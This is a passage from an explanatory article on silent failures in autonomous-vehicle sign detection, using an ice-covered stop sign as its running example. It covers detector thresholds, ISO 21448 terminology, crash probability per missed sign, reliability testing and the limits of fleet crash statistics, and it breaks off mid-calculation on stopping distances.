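# Detecting silent failures in autonomous vehicles: the stop sign missed under ice

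## How a car finds a stop sign and what makes a miss silent

Automated vehicles find road signs mostly with cameras and software trained on large numbers of labeled pictures. Some of the software's mistakes come to light because the car displays a warning or hits something. A silent failure is an error that triggers no warning and leads to no outcome, such as a crash, that would reveal it. Such errors tend to stay uncorrected because engineers have no reason to look for them.

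Suppose a self-driving car is traveling along a side road at 30 miles per hour toward a two-way stop, where only traffic on the side road must stop. Freezing rain fell overnight, and ice covers the face of the stop sign. The car crosses the main road without slowing down. Nobody happens to be coming, no warning light comes on in the dashboard, and the car reaches its destination on time.

### From the camera image to the brakes

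A camera behind the windshield captures many images, or frames, per second. In each frame, the detector, a learned program that finds objects such as signs, marks candidate regions that might hold a sign and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. It drops every candidate that scores below a fixed confidence threshold. A tracker links the remaining detections across frames, so that a detection or gap lasting only one frame does not add or remove a sign. The planner, which sets the car's speed and path, receives the resulting list of objects and brakes if the list includes a stop sign.

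A detector discards a weak signal when its score falls below the threshold. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained a sign detector on Belgian road pictures and set the threshold at 0.5. The detector missed 25% of the signs in ordinary test pictures, 50% with artificial rain added, and 60% with artificial fog. Yet it had often reacted to the signs it missed. Its internal layers usually still showed patches of strong activity, some of them where the sign stood, but the final score was too low to pass.

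A detector from 2019 is a poor guide to the miss rate of a car in 2026, though detectors still use scores and cutoffs. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran five more recent detectors on simulated approaches to a stop sign. They set any score under 0.20 to zero and counted the sign as found only if the mean of the five scores reached 0.75. Suppose an iced sign scores 0.3 on every detector (an invented figure). A single threshold of 0.5 would reject it. The two-cutoff scheme would also reject it, because each score would pass the first cutoff but the mean would be only 0.3.

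Lowering the threshold can catch more signs, but many weak candidates are not signs, and a car that accepts them will brake in traffic for no reason. Rahman and colleagues found that in rain or fog they would have had to accept every candidate the detector produced to match the fair-weather miss rate. Lowering the threshold also can't recover a sign if the ice is so thick that the detector proposes no candidate for it.

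The sign also has to pass the threshold early enough. Vassilev and colleagues compute the distance a car needs for a comfortable stop as

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

where $d$ is in meters, $s$ is the speed in kilometers per hour, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction between tire and road. At 30 miles per hour with a reaction time of one second, that gives about 26 meters on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and 51 meters on wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$). Their range for wet or icy asphalt goes down to 0.1, and there the formula gives roughly 107 meters. So the weather that hides the sign may also multiply by four the distance at which the detector has to find it.

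Scores do not always rise smoothly as the car approaches a sign. In one simulated run, at night and in rain, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The mean score climbed to 0.68 at about 17 meters, fell to 0.55 at about 14 meters, and passed 0.75 only at around 12.5 meters, well inside the stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues therefore require the score to stay above the threshold once it reaches it, because a sudden drop might make the software stop braking partway through. A late detection like this leaves traces, because the car brakes hard or stops beyond the line, but the score for the iced sign in the running example never reaches the threshold, so the brakes never engage.

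The planner's list includes only objects the detector found, not those it nearly found. If the list has no stop sign, it doesn't show whether the road has no sign or the detector missed one. On the side road, the planner therefore receives the same input as on an open stretch of highway, and driving on is the right response to that input. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a paper on how displays can help drivers with such failures, likewise notes that perception can fail while the planning downstream looks reasonable. A stored map that lists the sign could supply the missing information, but maps can be out of date, and in the running example the map lacks this sign.

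All of this describes research software. Production perception systems are proprietary, as *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out, so outsiders can rarely check which thresholds a car on the road uses. Some newer systems train one network from camera to steering and may have no explicit object list. In those systems, the weak signal would fade somewhere inside the network, which probably makes the loss harder to locate.

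### Signaled and unsignaled failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the source of the standard vocabulary for errors in computer systems. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A failure is signaled if a checking mechanism inside the system detects it and sends a warning, and unsignaled otherwise. The checking mechanism can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by not warning of a real failure.

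Ice can cause a miss that the car detects or one that stays silent, depending on whether it covers the camera or the sign. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations*, a page from an owner's manual, warns that sign recognition may fail when mud or wet snow obstructs the front of the camera. It separately lists the case where the sign itself is "covered with mud, snow, or frost". A blocked camera spoils much of the image for minutes, so software can test for the blockage and show a message. When the sign is covered, only a small patch of an otherwise sharp image is affected, and only for a few seconds. The camera is still working properly, so a test of it will find no fault.

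Researchers use the term "silent failure" in different ways. For Avižienis and colleagues, it means that the system delivers no service at all, like a networked computer that stops sending messages. The car at the iced sign keeps delivering service, but of the wrong kind. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) uses a meaning closer to the one needed here. It calls a failure silent when the vehicle gives the driver no explicit alert. Its examples include the 2016 Tesla crash in which the automation did not identify a truck. The vehicle did not signal that failure, but the crash revealed it. The miss at the iced sign meets a further condition, that nothing in the outcome reveals the error. Avižienis and colleagues remark that when a system's specification did not foresee a failure, people often recognize it only afterwards,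 from its consequences. They cannot discover a missed sign this way if the miss has no consequences.

Three neighboring ideas are easy to confuse with a silent failure.

A latent fault, which Avižienis and colleagues call dormant, is a weakness that has not yet caused an error. They distinguish faults (causes), errors (wrong internal states) and failures (wrong service). In July the detector is already weak at recognizing covered signs, but no sign has ice on it, so the car stops wherever it should. In January the ice activates the fault. The object list then lacks the stop sign, which is the error, and the car does not stop, which is the failure.

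If a car misses a stop sign and crosses in front of a delivery van, the van's driver may brake hard and honk. Even without a collision, that driver knows what happened, and the car's sensor recording contains a close approach that somebody could search for. If the main road is empty, there is no such driver and no close approach to find. Whether the road is empty is a matter of chance, and the more often it is, the longer the weakness can last before a crash exposes it.

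A traffic violation is a legal category and is weak evidence about how well a car perceived a sign. A car whose software detects a clean stop sign, slows to walking pace and rolls over the line has broken the rule even though its detector worked correctly. Depending on the local traffic code, driving past a sign that no careful person could read may not be an offense. It is still reasonable to call this a failure of the automated car, because the intersection required a stop and the car did not make one. People could dispute this, and Avižienis and colleagues accept that identifying a failure sometimes takes judgment.

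A missed stop sign is harder to detect when another car reaches the intersection first and stops. The automated car behind it has missed the sign but stops too, because its software keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. A bystander would see nothing wrong. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error becomes a failure depends partly on redundancy, and some redundancy prevents failures without having been designed to. Here, gap-keeping, which exists to prevent rear-end collisions, also keeps the car from running the sign. In the same taxonomy, a component has failed once an error appears in its output, even if the whole system still delivers correct service.

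The car stops behind the car ahead even though its detector has missed the sign. When the car ahead pulls away, the follower must make its own stop at the line, but with no sign detected, it may simply follow the other car through. It is reasonable to count this as a silent failure of the detector, since the same car on the same morning would have driven straight through with nobody in front of it. This failure is also harder to find than a miss with no car ahead, because the record of the car's speed shows a stop.

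### The vocabulary of ISO 21448

The car misses the sign even though its camera and computer work and its software runs as its programmers intended. The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, so it is of little help here. ISO (2022), the international standards body, published ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, for hazards in systems that work as built. It applies to driving functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms, and it identifies machine learning in particular as an area where these hazards arise.

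The central term, functional insufficiency, covers both gaps in the specification and limits of technical performance. The specification has a gap if, for instance, the developers never listed some uncommon sign among those the system must handle. A sensor's short range is a limit of performance, and so are low scores on ice-covered signs. If the developers' requirements never mentioned covered signs, the specification has a gap as well.

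An insufficiency leads to an unwanted reaction only when a specific circumstance, called a triggering condition, sets it off. Here the triggering condition is the ice. The result in a single component is called an output insufficiency, which in this case is the sign's missing entry in the object list. That contributes to hazardous behavior of the whole vehicle, which crosses without stopping. ISO gives an example of the reverse error, in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the highway. A driver is more likely to complain about that error than about a missed sign.

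The scheme resembles the chain of fault, error and failure in the computing literature, and ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults. The scheme adds a clear distinction between hazardous behavior and harm. Hazardous behavior leads to harm only if the scenario allows someone to be hurt, such as when a van is on the main road, and nobody gets the situation under control in time. At the empty intersection, the sequence got as far as hazardous behavior. The car met the standard's definition of it even though no van was there.

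The standard also covers the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which developers specify that an automated driving system should work, such as kinds of road, times of day, weather and speed. In one ISO example, a driver switches on a highway function in town, and the vehicle does not detect or react to a stop sign. The standard counts that as misuse by the driver. Such misuse can't explain the missed sign in the running example, because the car is on a road it is meant to handle.

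Excluding icy weather from the operational design domain would help during freezing rain, but it would help less the next morning, when the sky is clear and the road has been salted but the sign stays iced over until noon. Limits on the domain work best for conditions that a car can measure or look up, such as rainfall or temperature. To detect ice on a particular sign, the car would have to perceive the sign's face, which is the step that fails.

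ISO foresees that some insufficiencies will stay unknown until customers are driving the cars. The 2022 edition of its standard added a clause on this operation phase, and the standard gives field monitoring of incidents as an example of what to do in it. But a car that misses a stop sign and crosses an empty road causes no incident, so the monitoring won't record the miss unless someone has built it to look for missed signs.

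### With a driver and without one

Who might notice the miss depends on how much of the driving the system has taken over. ISO uses the levels of driving automation from the engineering society SAE International:

| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who steps in when something goes wrong | Restricted to certain roads or conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
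| 0 (none) | the human | the human | the human | does not apply |
| 1 (assistance) | human and car together | the human | the human | yes |
| 2 (partial) | the car | the human | the human | yes |
| 3 (conditional) | the car | the car | a human on standby | yes |
| 4 (high) | the car | the car | the car | yes |
| 5 (full) | the car | the car | the car | no |

At levels 1 and 2 (supervised driver assistance), the driver remains responsible for seeing the stop sign and is in effect a second detector. If the driver recognizes the white octagon and brakes, the miss is no longer entirely silent, because the car can record that a human stepped in.

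How well a driver catches a silent failure depends on the cues available. Mole and colleagues report that in earlier laboratory studies, drivers responded to silent steering failures within about one to two seconds when the need to act was obvious and urgent. In their own driving simulator, where the automation began to steer slightly wrong without warning, the delay varied with the severity of the failure and how mentally busy the driver was. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 13 to 27 meters in one to two seconds, and the upper figure is as much as its whole stopping distance on a dry road. A driver can see a car drifting out of its lane, but at the iced stop sign the only cue is that the car does not begin to brake. The ice may also have hidden the sign from the driver. If so, the same ice has defeated both the car and the driver, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

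The dashboard seems to give drivers little help, though the closest evidence from production cars concerns lane markings. Yang and colleagues analyzed 39,800 seconds of real driving in 13 models from three manufacturers. They compared each car's display, which showed whether the lane was detected, with the confidence of a separate vision system that watched the same road from the windshield. When that confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the display never reported a loss in half of the episodes. The share was 54% for Hyundai, 50% for Toyota and 10% for Honda. Displays that did report a loss typically did so at once, so slow warnings don't explain the other episodes. When the display failed to report a loss and the driver was not in control of the steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected the lane.

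The comparison is limited because low confidence in the separate system does not prove that the car's own camera had lost the lane, and because the recordings come from a collection of difficult drives. Still, the gap between Honda and the other two suggests that more complete reporting is possible.

The problem is likely worse for stop signs. Software can assume that most roads have lane markings, so a "not detected" message on a lane display is informative. Most stretches of road have no stop sign, so showing that message whenever the car detects none would be useless. Showing it only for missed signs would require another source of information about where the signs are.

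At level 3, the system watches the road and the user must take over when required. If the car misses a sign without detecting the miss, nothing triggers a takeover request. At level 4, the level of driverless taxis, the system also handles the fallback, so passengers have no duty to watch the road. Some passengers will notice that the car did not stop, and a few may report it. Otherwise, the operator learns of the miss only if another program flags it during the drive or somebody finds it later in the recording.

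## Probability theory: how many misses pass before one causes a crash

When no program flags a missed sign and nobody searches the recording, the weakness stays hidden until a miss causes a crash. Probability theory provides a way to estimate how many misses come first. Outsiders can't measure the necessary quantities for automated cars, so the calculation must start from assumed values. Studies of human drivers offer a rough check on them.

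### From a miss to a crash

After a car misses a stop sign, two more things have to go wrong before it hits anyone. Another road user must be in conflict with it, meaning that the two would reach the same spot at nearly the same time if neither changed speed or direction. Then neither of them manages to avoid the collision. The chance of a crash per miss is the product of the two probabilities:

$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{miss}) = P(\text{conflict} \mid \text{miss}) \times P(\text{no avoidance} \mid \text{conflict})$$

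In an example with invented figures, the car misses the sign in 1 of 10,000 approaches, 1 miss in 50 leads to a conflict, and avoidance fails in 1 conflict in 20. The probability that a miss causes a crash is then 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000, which means an average of one crash per 1,000 misses, or one per 10 million approaches.

Now suppose that ice causes five misses in a winter. The chance that at least one of them ends in a crash is

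$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5%. At that pace, a crash would come once in 200 winters on average, and the car would have to miss about 690 signs before the odds of a crash reached one half. A fleet gets there sooner. If 1,000 cars each missed five iced signs, they would have about five such crashes in a single winter, after 5,000 misses.

The formula for five misses assumes they are independent and equally dangerous. Real misses are probably neither, since icy roads also lengthen the stopping distance of a car that brakes late for the van. Traffic may be lighter on icy mornings, though, which would reduce the risk of a crash.

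### What human drivers do at stop signs

The assumed conflict rate is realistic for a quiet country road. *Guidelines for Signing and Marking of Low-Volume Rural Roads*, by Walton, Mounce and Stockton, calculates how often vehicles would conflict at an intersection with no signs, assuming random arrivals over a 12-hour day. It counts a conflict when two vehicles on crossing roads would enter the intersection within three seconds of each other. With 100 vehicles a day on one road and 300 on the other, it predicts 2.03 conflicts a day. That is one conflict per 49 crossings for vehicles on the quieter road. With 100 vehicles a day on each road, the rate is one per 147 crossings.

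These figures could easily be off by a factor of two, because the method divides the day into three-second slots and ignores pairs of vehicles that arrive close together but in different slots. The amount of traffic affects them more, and on a main road with 3,000 vehicles a day the same method would give a conflict in roughly one crossing out of five.

The assumption about avoidance fits much less well. Walton and colleagues took a rate of about 33 crashes per 100,000 conflicts, or 1 in 3,000, from earlier field data, while the example assumes 1 in 20. Much of the gap comes from their definition of a conflict, which covers any encounter in which a driver would have to change speed or direction to keep a comfortable distance. Most such encounters are mild. The drivers were also human, and both could be watching for each other. An automated car that has missed the sign might still detect the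 van and brake for it. But its planner has no stop sign on its list and may predict that the van will give way, while the van's driver expects the car to stop.

| Assumptions | Conflicts per miss | Failed avoidance per conflict | Misses per crash | Chance that five misses cause a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Rates from Walton and colleagues | 1 in 49 | 1 in 3,000 | 147,000 | 0.003% |
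| Busy main road with a blocked view (invented) | 1 in 5 | 1 in 4 | 20 | 23% |

Even in the last row, the winter most likely ends without a crash.

Human drivers often disobey stop signs, so data on them should help show how often a missed sign leads to a crash. In an informal count for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*, reporters filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections. About 24% stopped fully, 71% rolled through slowly and 5.5% did not stop at all. *Analysis of Rural Intersection Accidents Caused by Stop Sign Violation* (Stokes, Rys and colleagues, 2000) cites a more systematic count, with a violation rate of 67.6% at 142 urban sites. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motorist Compliance With Standard Traffic Control Devices* (1989) covers six kinds of violation at more than 900 sites in four US states. It reports that violations were common and the resulting conflicts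 "insignificant". An older study of 66 intersections, which Stokes and colleagues summarize, found no correlation between stop-sign violations and crashes.

These numbers probably understate the crash risk of a blind miss. Most of the human violations were rolling stops by drivers who knew the sign was there and had slowed enough to look. Drivers also took traffic into account. In the Federal Highway Administration's field data, violations per vehicle fell from about 0.74 where cross traffic was lightest to between 0.50 and 0.56 where it exceeded 900 vehicles an hour. The 66-intersection study likewise found more violations where drivers had a clear view. Ice hides a sign from the detector whether or not cross traffic is coming, so a larger share of the car's misses should end in conflict.

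Comparisons between whole intersections avoid part of this problem, since they include every driver who passes. Iowa State University (2018) found that at rural intersections with fewer than about 150 vehicles a day, the type of control made a negligible difference to safety as long as drivers could see far enough. Above that volume, intersections without signs had more crashes than those with stop signs, and the difference grew with traffic. The comparison with a missed sign is imperfect, because drivers at an unsigned intersection know that cross traffic has no stop sign either. Still, a car could probably run the stop signs at the quietest intersections for years without a visible effect on crash statistics.

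An analyst would also find little about ice in crash records. In the Kansas data that Stokes and colleagues collected for 1994 to 1996, only about 2% of angle collisions at rural intersections on state highways happened in snow, sleet or freezing rain.

### Proving reliability by driving

A long drive without failures puts a limit on the failure rate. Suppose an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So after $n$ trials without the event, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

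To show that a car misses fewer than 1 stop sign in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 approaches without a miss. That works only if the tester knows where the signs are and checks each approach. Without those checks, the tester knows only that the car made 30,000 approaches without a crash, which limits the crash rate to 1 in 10,000. If one miss in 1,000 causes a crash, a car with that record could still be missing one stop sign in ten. The tester would then need 30 million approaches without a crash to show that the car misses fewer than 1 sign in 10,000.

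The best-known application to cars is *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It concluded that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The lower figure follows from the rule of three. If human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet needs 300 million miles without one to show that it does no worse. Kalra and Paddock expected the driving to take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years, but a larger fleet would need less time. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 300 million miles is 10 million hours, which 10,000 cars could drive in 1,000 hours each.

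Aircraft software faces a far stricter requirement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure. Cars don't need to be that reliable to match human drivers, so Butler and Finelli's pessimism only partly applies to them. A large fleet can produce reasonably good statistics on fatal crashes overall.

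It has a harder time showing that a particular repair has worked. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will last for another period of the same length. Five winters without a failure would thus justify an even bet on the next five. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to come from another long run. Retraining a detector on iced signs may change its scores on faded ones, and a fleet that gets new software every few weeks rarely completes a long run on any version.

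All these methods assume that somebody recognizes a failure when it occurs. Butler and Finelli mention in passing that testers must also determine whether each of the program's answers is correct, and that this often takes much longer than running the program. Recognizing the failure is the main difficulty with a missed stop sign. If the car runs the sign without crashing, an observer who relies on crashes to detect failures would count that minute as failure-free driving and become more confident that the car is safe.

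### Rare conditions and the heavy tail

Testing also becomes less productive as it goes on. Littlewood and Strigini describe a program as having many faults, each causing failures at its own rate. If engineers repair each fault once it causes a failure, the frequent ones tend to go first, and those that remain take longer to find and each add less to the failure rate. At the 40th failure of one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. At the 130th, it was 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

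Koopman (2018), an autonomous vehicle safety engineer, applied this to roads. In his example, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and the test program covers a billion miles. Suppose first that there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the testers still see about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, and together they cover only about 1% of the kinds that exist. Fixing all of them raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

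The two cars perform identically at the start but differ in how their risk is spread. Koopman says a distribution has a heavy tail when much of its total lies in very rare kinds of event. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he says a heavy tail could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. He marked the heavy tail with a question mark on his slides, and whether triggering conditions have one still seems to be an open question. Related evidence comes from *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a power law describes the variability of both human and automated driving well, especially at the extremes. Under a power law, values become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. That finding is about how vehicles move, though, and a car may still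 drive smoothly when it misses a sign.

Ice on a stop sign is common in a cold region, so it may belong in Koopman's easier version, with the 100 common surprises. But he assumes that the testers notice each surprise. Suppose instead that they learn of a surprise only when it causes a crash, and that one in 1,000 does. Of the 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, they would then learn of about one. They would fix one kind out of 100, and the distance between surprises would rise from 1 million to 1.01 million miles, the same as in the harder version, where each kind of surprise is very rare.

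Engineers can estimate which version they are in if they have a fair sample of misses sorted by cause. The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next case will be of a kind not seen before:

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases observed and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose reviewers have found 200 missed signs, and 30 causes appear only once among them, such as a sticker, a bent pole or a wreath. The chance that the next miss has a new cause is then about 30/200, or 15%. In Koopman's version with 100 kinds, almost none would have occurred exactly once after a billion miles, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, it would be about 99%.

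The estimate depends on how finely people sort the causes, because "ice" is one kind and "ice at dawn on a tilted sign" may be another. It also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the sample. If the sample holds only misses that led to a crash or a complaint, a low value means engineers have seen most causes of crashes and complaints, but they might never have seen the iced sign.

### The correction loop

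Developers improve a detector by collecting examples of its errors, labeling them, retraining on them and sending the new version to the cars. People cannot review every mile of driving, so an automatic rule has to pick out the examples. Suppose the car saves a recording whenever it crashes, a human takes over, or the software reports low confidence.

None of the three triggers for saving a recording occurs at the iced sign. The main road is empty, so the miss causes no crash, and a driver can't see the sign any better than the car can, so has no reason to step in. Low confidence would trigger a recording only if the developers had set the software to save weak candidates, and the detector may find no candidate at all under thick ice. Without a recording, the next training set contains no such sign, and the next version of the detector misses it again.

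A loop like this can look more successful than it is. Imagine that a detector misses 1,000 faded signs and 1,000 iced ones in a year. Drivers can read a faded sign, so they intervene in 1 in 5 of those misses, but people notice only 1 in 1,000 of the iced misses. The engineers receive 200 reports about faded signs and one about ice. They fix the detector's handling of faded signs, and reports drop by 99.5%, although the car still misses half as many signs as before. In Littlewood and Strigini's account, frequent faults are fixed first because they cause more failures. Here the two weaknesses cause equally many misses, and the engineers fix the faded-sign weakness first because people notice it more often.

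False alarms are easy to notice. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation that found sudden braking was the most common cause of injury among people testing autonomous vehicles. Engadget also mentions a four-year federal inquiry into Teslas that braked for no reason. A developer who hears a lot about needless braking and almost nothing about missed signs has a reason to raise the confidence threshold, even though this causes more misses. It is hard to know from outside whether companies have done this.

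### Misses that harm no one

One objection is that if 999 misses in 1,000 hurt nobody, engineers could spend their time on errors that hurt people. Drivers roll through stop signs every day, and Federal Highway Administration researchers judged the safety risk to be low.

The objection has some force for one car on one quiet road, but it weakens as the fleet grows. If 10,000 cars each pass 20 stop signs a day and miss 1 in 10,000, they miss 20 signs a day between them. At one crash per 1,000 misses, they have a crash about every 50 days. The car's own behavior was as risky in each of the other misses as in the one that caused the crash, which differed only because a van was there. An engineer who studies only the crash ignores 999 earlier examples of the same error that harmed no one.

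Such errors also cluster, which the average rate doesn't show. After a night of freezing rain, every north-facing sign in a county may be iced over, and every car with the same software will have the same trouble reading them. The miss rate that morning could be hundreds of times higher than the yearly average, while human drivers on the main road still expect side traffic to stop.

Another argument does not depend on expected harm. Koopman and Widen list several conditions that an acceptably safe automated vehicle must meet, and avoiding negligent driving is a separate condition from causing less harm overall. On that view, a car that crosses a main road without checking whether it must stop has done something wrong, whether or not it crashes. Readers who think only outcomes count will find this unpersuasive, but they still have to answer the argument from fleet arithmetic.

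The objection is right about priorities. The Iowa results suggest that a missed sign at an intersection with 100 vehicles a day adds little risk, at least where drivers can see far enough. Engineers with limited time should weight misses by the traffic on the crossing road, which requires finding the misses first.

### What fleet crash rates measure

The record of robotaxis poses a more serious challenge, because a fleet that crashes far less than people do seems unlikely to be missing many stop signs. Engadget reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that vehicles of the robotaxi company Waymo were involved in roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. Waymo's own figures show 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Tesla's robotaxis did worse than human drivers when they were introduced in Austin, Texas, so Waymo's good record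 doesn't apply to robotaxis in general.

The crash rate is poor evidence about any single weakness, such as missed stop signs, which cause few of the crashes. Suppose a fleet has 3 crashes of any kind per million miles and passes one stop sign per mile (both figures invented). At the miss rate from the running example, it misses 100 signs per million miles, and these cause 0.1 crashes. Over 50 million miles, the fleet would have about 150 crashes, 5 of them from missed signs. If a software update doubled the misses, the expected total would rise to 155. Chance alone moves a count of 150 up or down by about 12, so nobody would notice the increase.

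Even a large physical change to stop signs can be hard to detect in crash counts. The Federal Highway Administration compared crashes before and after highway agencies installed more reflective stop signs at 339 sites in Connecticut and South Carolina. It found fewer crashes of certain types and at certain kinds of intersection, such as those with little approaching traffic.

Reliability also depends on where a fleet drives. Littlewood and Strigini warned that reliability always refers to a particular environment and that testers could not predict it for a different one. San Antonio and Los Angeles, two of the cities where Engadget reports robotaxis blocking traffic, rarely have ice on their signs. Millions of safe miles there are evidence of how a fleet handles sun glare and faded paint, but provide almost no evidence of how it would handle iced signs in a Minnesota January.

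Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a reduction in net statistical harm "only the starting point". The reduction still matters, but his point seems fair, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still have a weakness that its engineers would fix in a week if they knew about it.

### Whether near misses predict crashes

If crashes are too rare to learn from, near misses seem an obvious substitute because they are more frequent, cars can record them, and nobody gets hurt. In the running example, five missed stop signs have a 0.5% chance of causing a crash but about a 10% chance, twenty times higher, of causing at least one conflict.

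Traffic engineers have long used conflicts, or near misses, to estimate crash risk. They reason that a near miss and a crash have the same causes until the last second or two, so a place or program that produces more near misses will also produce more crashes. Walton and colleagues convert conflicts into expected crashes at a fixed rate, for which they found values between 25 and 35 crashes per 100,000 conflicts. Stokes and colleagues cite guidelines under which four conflicts per 1,000 vehicles may indicate that drivers are mistaking a two-way stop for a four-way stop.

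Skeptics doubt that the rate is stable enough. It depends on who is driving and on how a conflict is defined, as the gap between 1 in 3,000 and the assumed 1 in 20 shows. Two attentive people who pass within a second of each other may have had the situation under control, while an automated car that never detected the van may have missed it by luck. Counting each as one near miss mixes very different risks. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem in simulation, where models fitted to real driving often fail to produce realistic collision rates. They attribute this largely to a poor description of the extremes, which a model may get wrong even when it fits thousands of ordinary encounters.

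The lack of correlation between violations and crashes at 66 stop-sign intersections is only weak evidence for the skeptics. Most violations happen with nobody around, so a violation is a much less serious event than a near miss. Crashes at any single quiet intersection are also so rare that 66 intersections may be too few to reveal a modest link. The experts whom the Federal Highway Administration convened in the 1980s thought the relationship was poorly understood and asked for violation and crash data from the same places.

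Much of this dispute does not matter to engineers looking for errors, because they do not need near misses to forecast the number of crashes. A single recording of the car crossing in front of a braking van is enough to show that it missed the sign, whatever the general ratio may be. However, a near miss can only happen when there is other traffic. In about nine winters out of ten, the five misses in the running example would cause no conflict, and a search for close approaches would find nothing.

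## Controlled tests: sign recognition under snow, ice and occlusion

In a controlled test, the tester knows where the stop sign is and can count every miss, even when no other vehicle is coming. The tester can also show a detector the same sign with and without snow and compare the results. Researchers have run many tests with fog, rain, falling snow and dirty lenses, but few with ice on the sign itself. The existing tests still give some idea of how a detector would handle an iced sign.

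### What ice takes away from a sign

A camera can recognize an American stop sign by its red color, white letters, sharp octagonal outline and, at night, its brightness. The sign's retroreflective sheeting contains tiny glass beads or prisms that reflect light back toward where it came from, so headlights make the sign look bright to both the driver and the camera behind the windshield.

The loss depends on the kind of ice. Freezing rain often leaves a clear glaze, and the sign's red color and letters may show through it in daylight. Frost and bubbly ice look white because they scatter light, and wind-driven wet snow can cover the whole face. Even a clear glaze can spoil the retroreflection, because its uneven surface bends the headlight beam on the way in and out. The car in the running example might detect the sign at noon and miss it at six in the morning under the same ice.

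A stop sign's outline has the best chance of staying recognizable under snow. Only stop signs are octagonal in the United States, so a person can recognize one that is completely white. But snow can round the corners, and a white octagon has little edge contrast against a snowy field. Weak edges and hidden characters also caused errors in early sign readers. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) describes a speed-limit reader that failed on 11% of the signs in French videos. Most of these failures were missed signs, usually because noise or an obstruction kept the program from separating the digits, and sometimes because the sign's edges had too little contrast. A modern detector has no separate step for reading characters, but it may give a blank octagon a low score if nearly every stop sign in its training pictures was red with white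 letters.

Other sensors recover some of this. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so it can detect a flat plate on a post in complete darkness, whatever the plate's color. It has trouble resolving the plate's shape. A standard sign is about 76 centimeters wide, and a lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart (an assumed figure) would place only about four points across it at 50 meters, too few to tell an octagon from a square. Many lidars also record how strongly each pulse returns, and a clean sign stands out because of its reflective sheeting. Ice would weaken that signal too. Radar can detect the metal but cannot read the sign, and it usually locates objects too coarsely to show their outline.

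Rajamani, a mechanical engineer at the University of Minnesota, explains in *Addressing Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles on Winter Roads* that laser pulses can bounce off falling snow, which makes lidar less reliable during a storm. Rajamani adds that lidar combined with a detailed map can locate a car within its lane when snow hides the markings. For a sign covered in ice, the map would supply the information hidden by the ice, and the lidar would only confirm the car's position.

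### Late detections and stopping distance

The most useful recent test measures whether the detector finds the sign early enough. Vassilev and colleagues, whose simulated approaches with five detectors were described earlier, also ran a test with a real car. A human drove it toward a stop sign partly hidden by a person, and the detectors processed the camera's pictures. As in the simulation, the sign counted as found when the mean score reached 0.75.

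At 25 miles per hour, their formula gives a stopping distance of a little over 19 meters on dry asphalt. The mean score stayed at or near zero from 39 meters down to 19 meters, where the car would have had to begin its stop. It then rose steeply and passed 0.75 just before the 13-meter mark.

Suppose the car had been driving itself and had reacted to the sign at 13 meters. With a reaction time of one second, it would have covered 11.2 meters before the brakes engaged. Braking takes another 8.6 meters on dry asphalt, and only 1.8 were left. The same calculation for other surfaces, using friction values from the range that Vassilev and colleagues give, shows how much worse the outcome gets:

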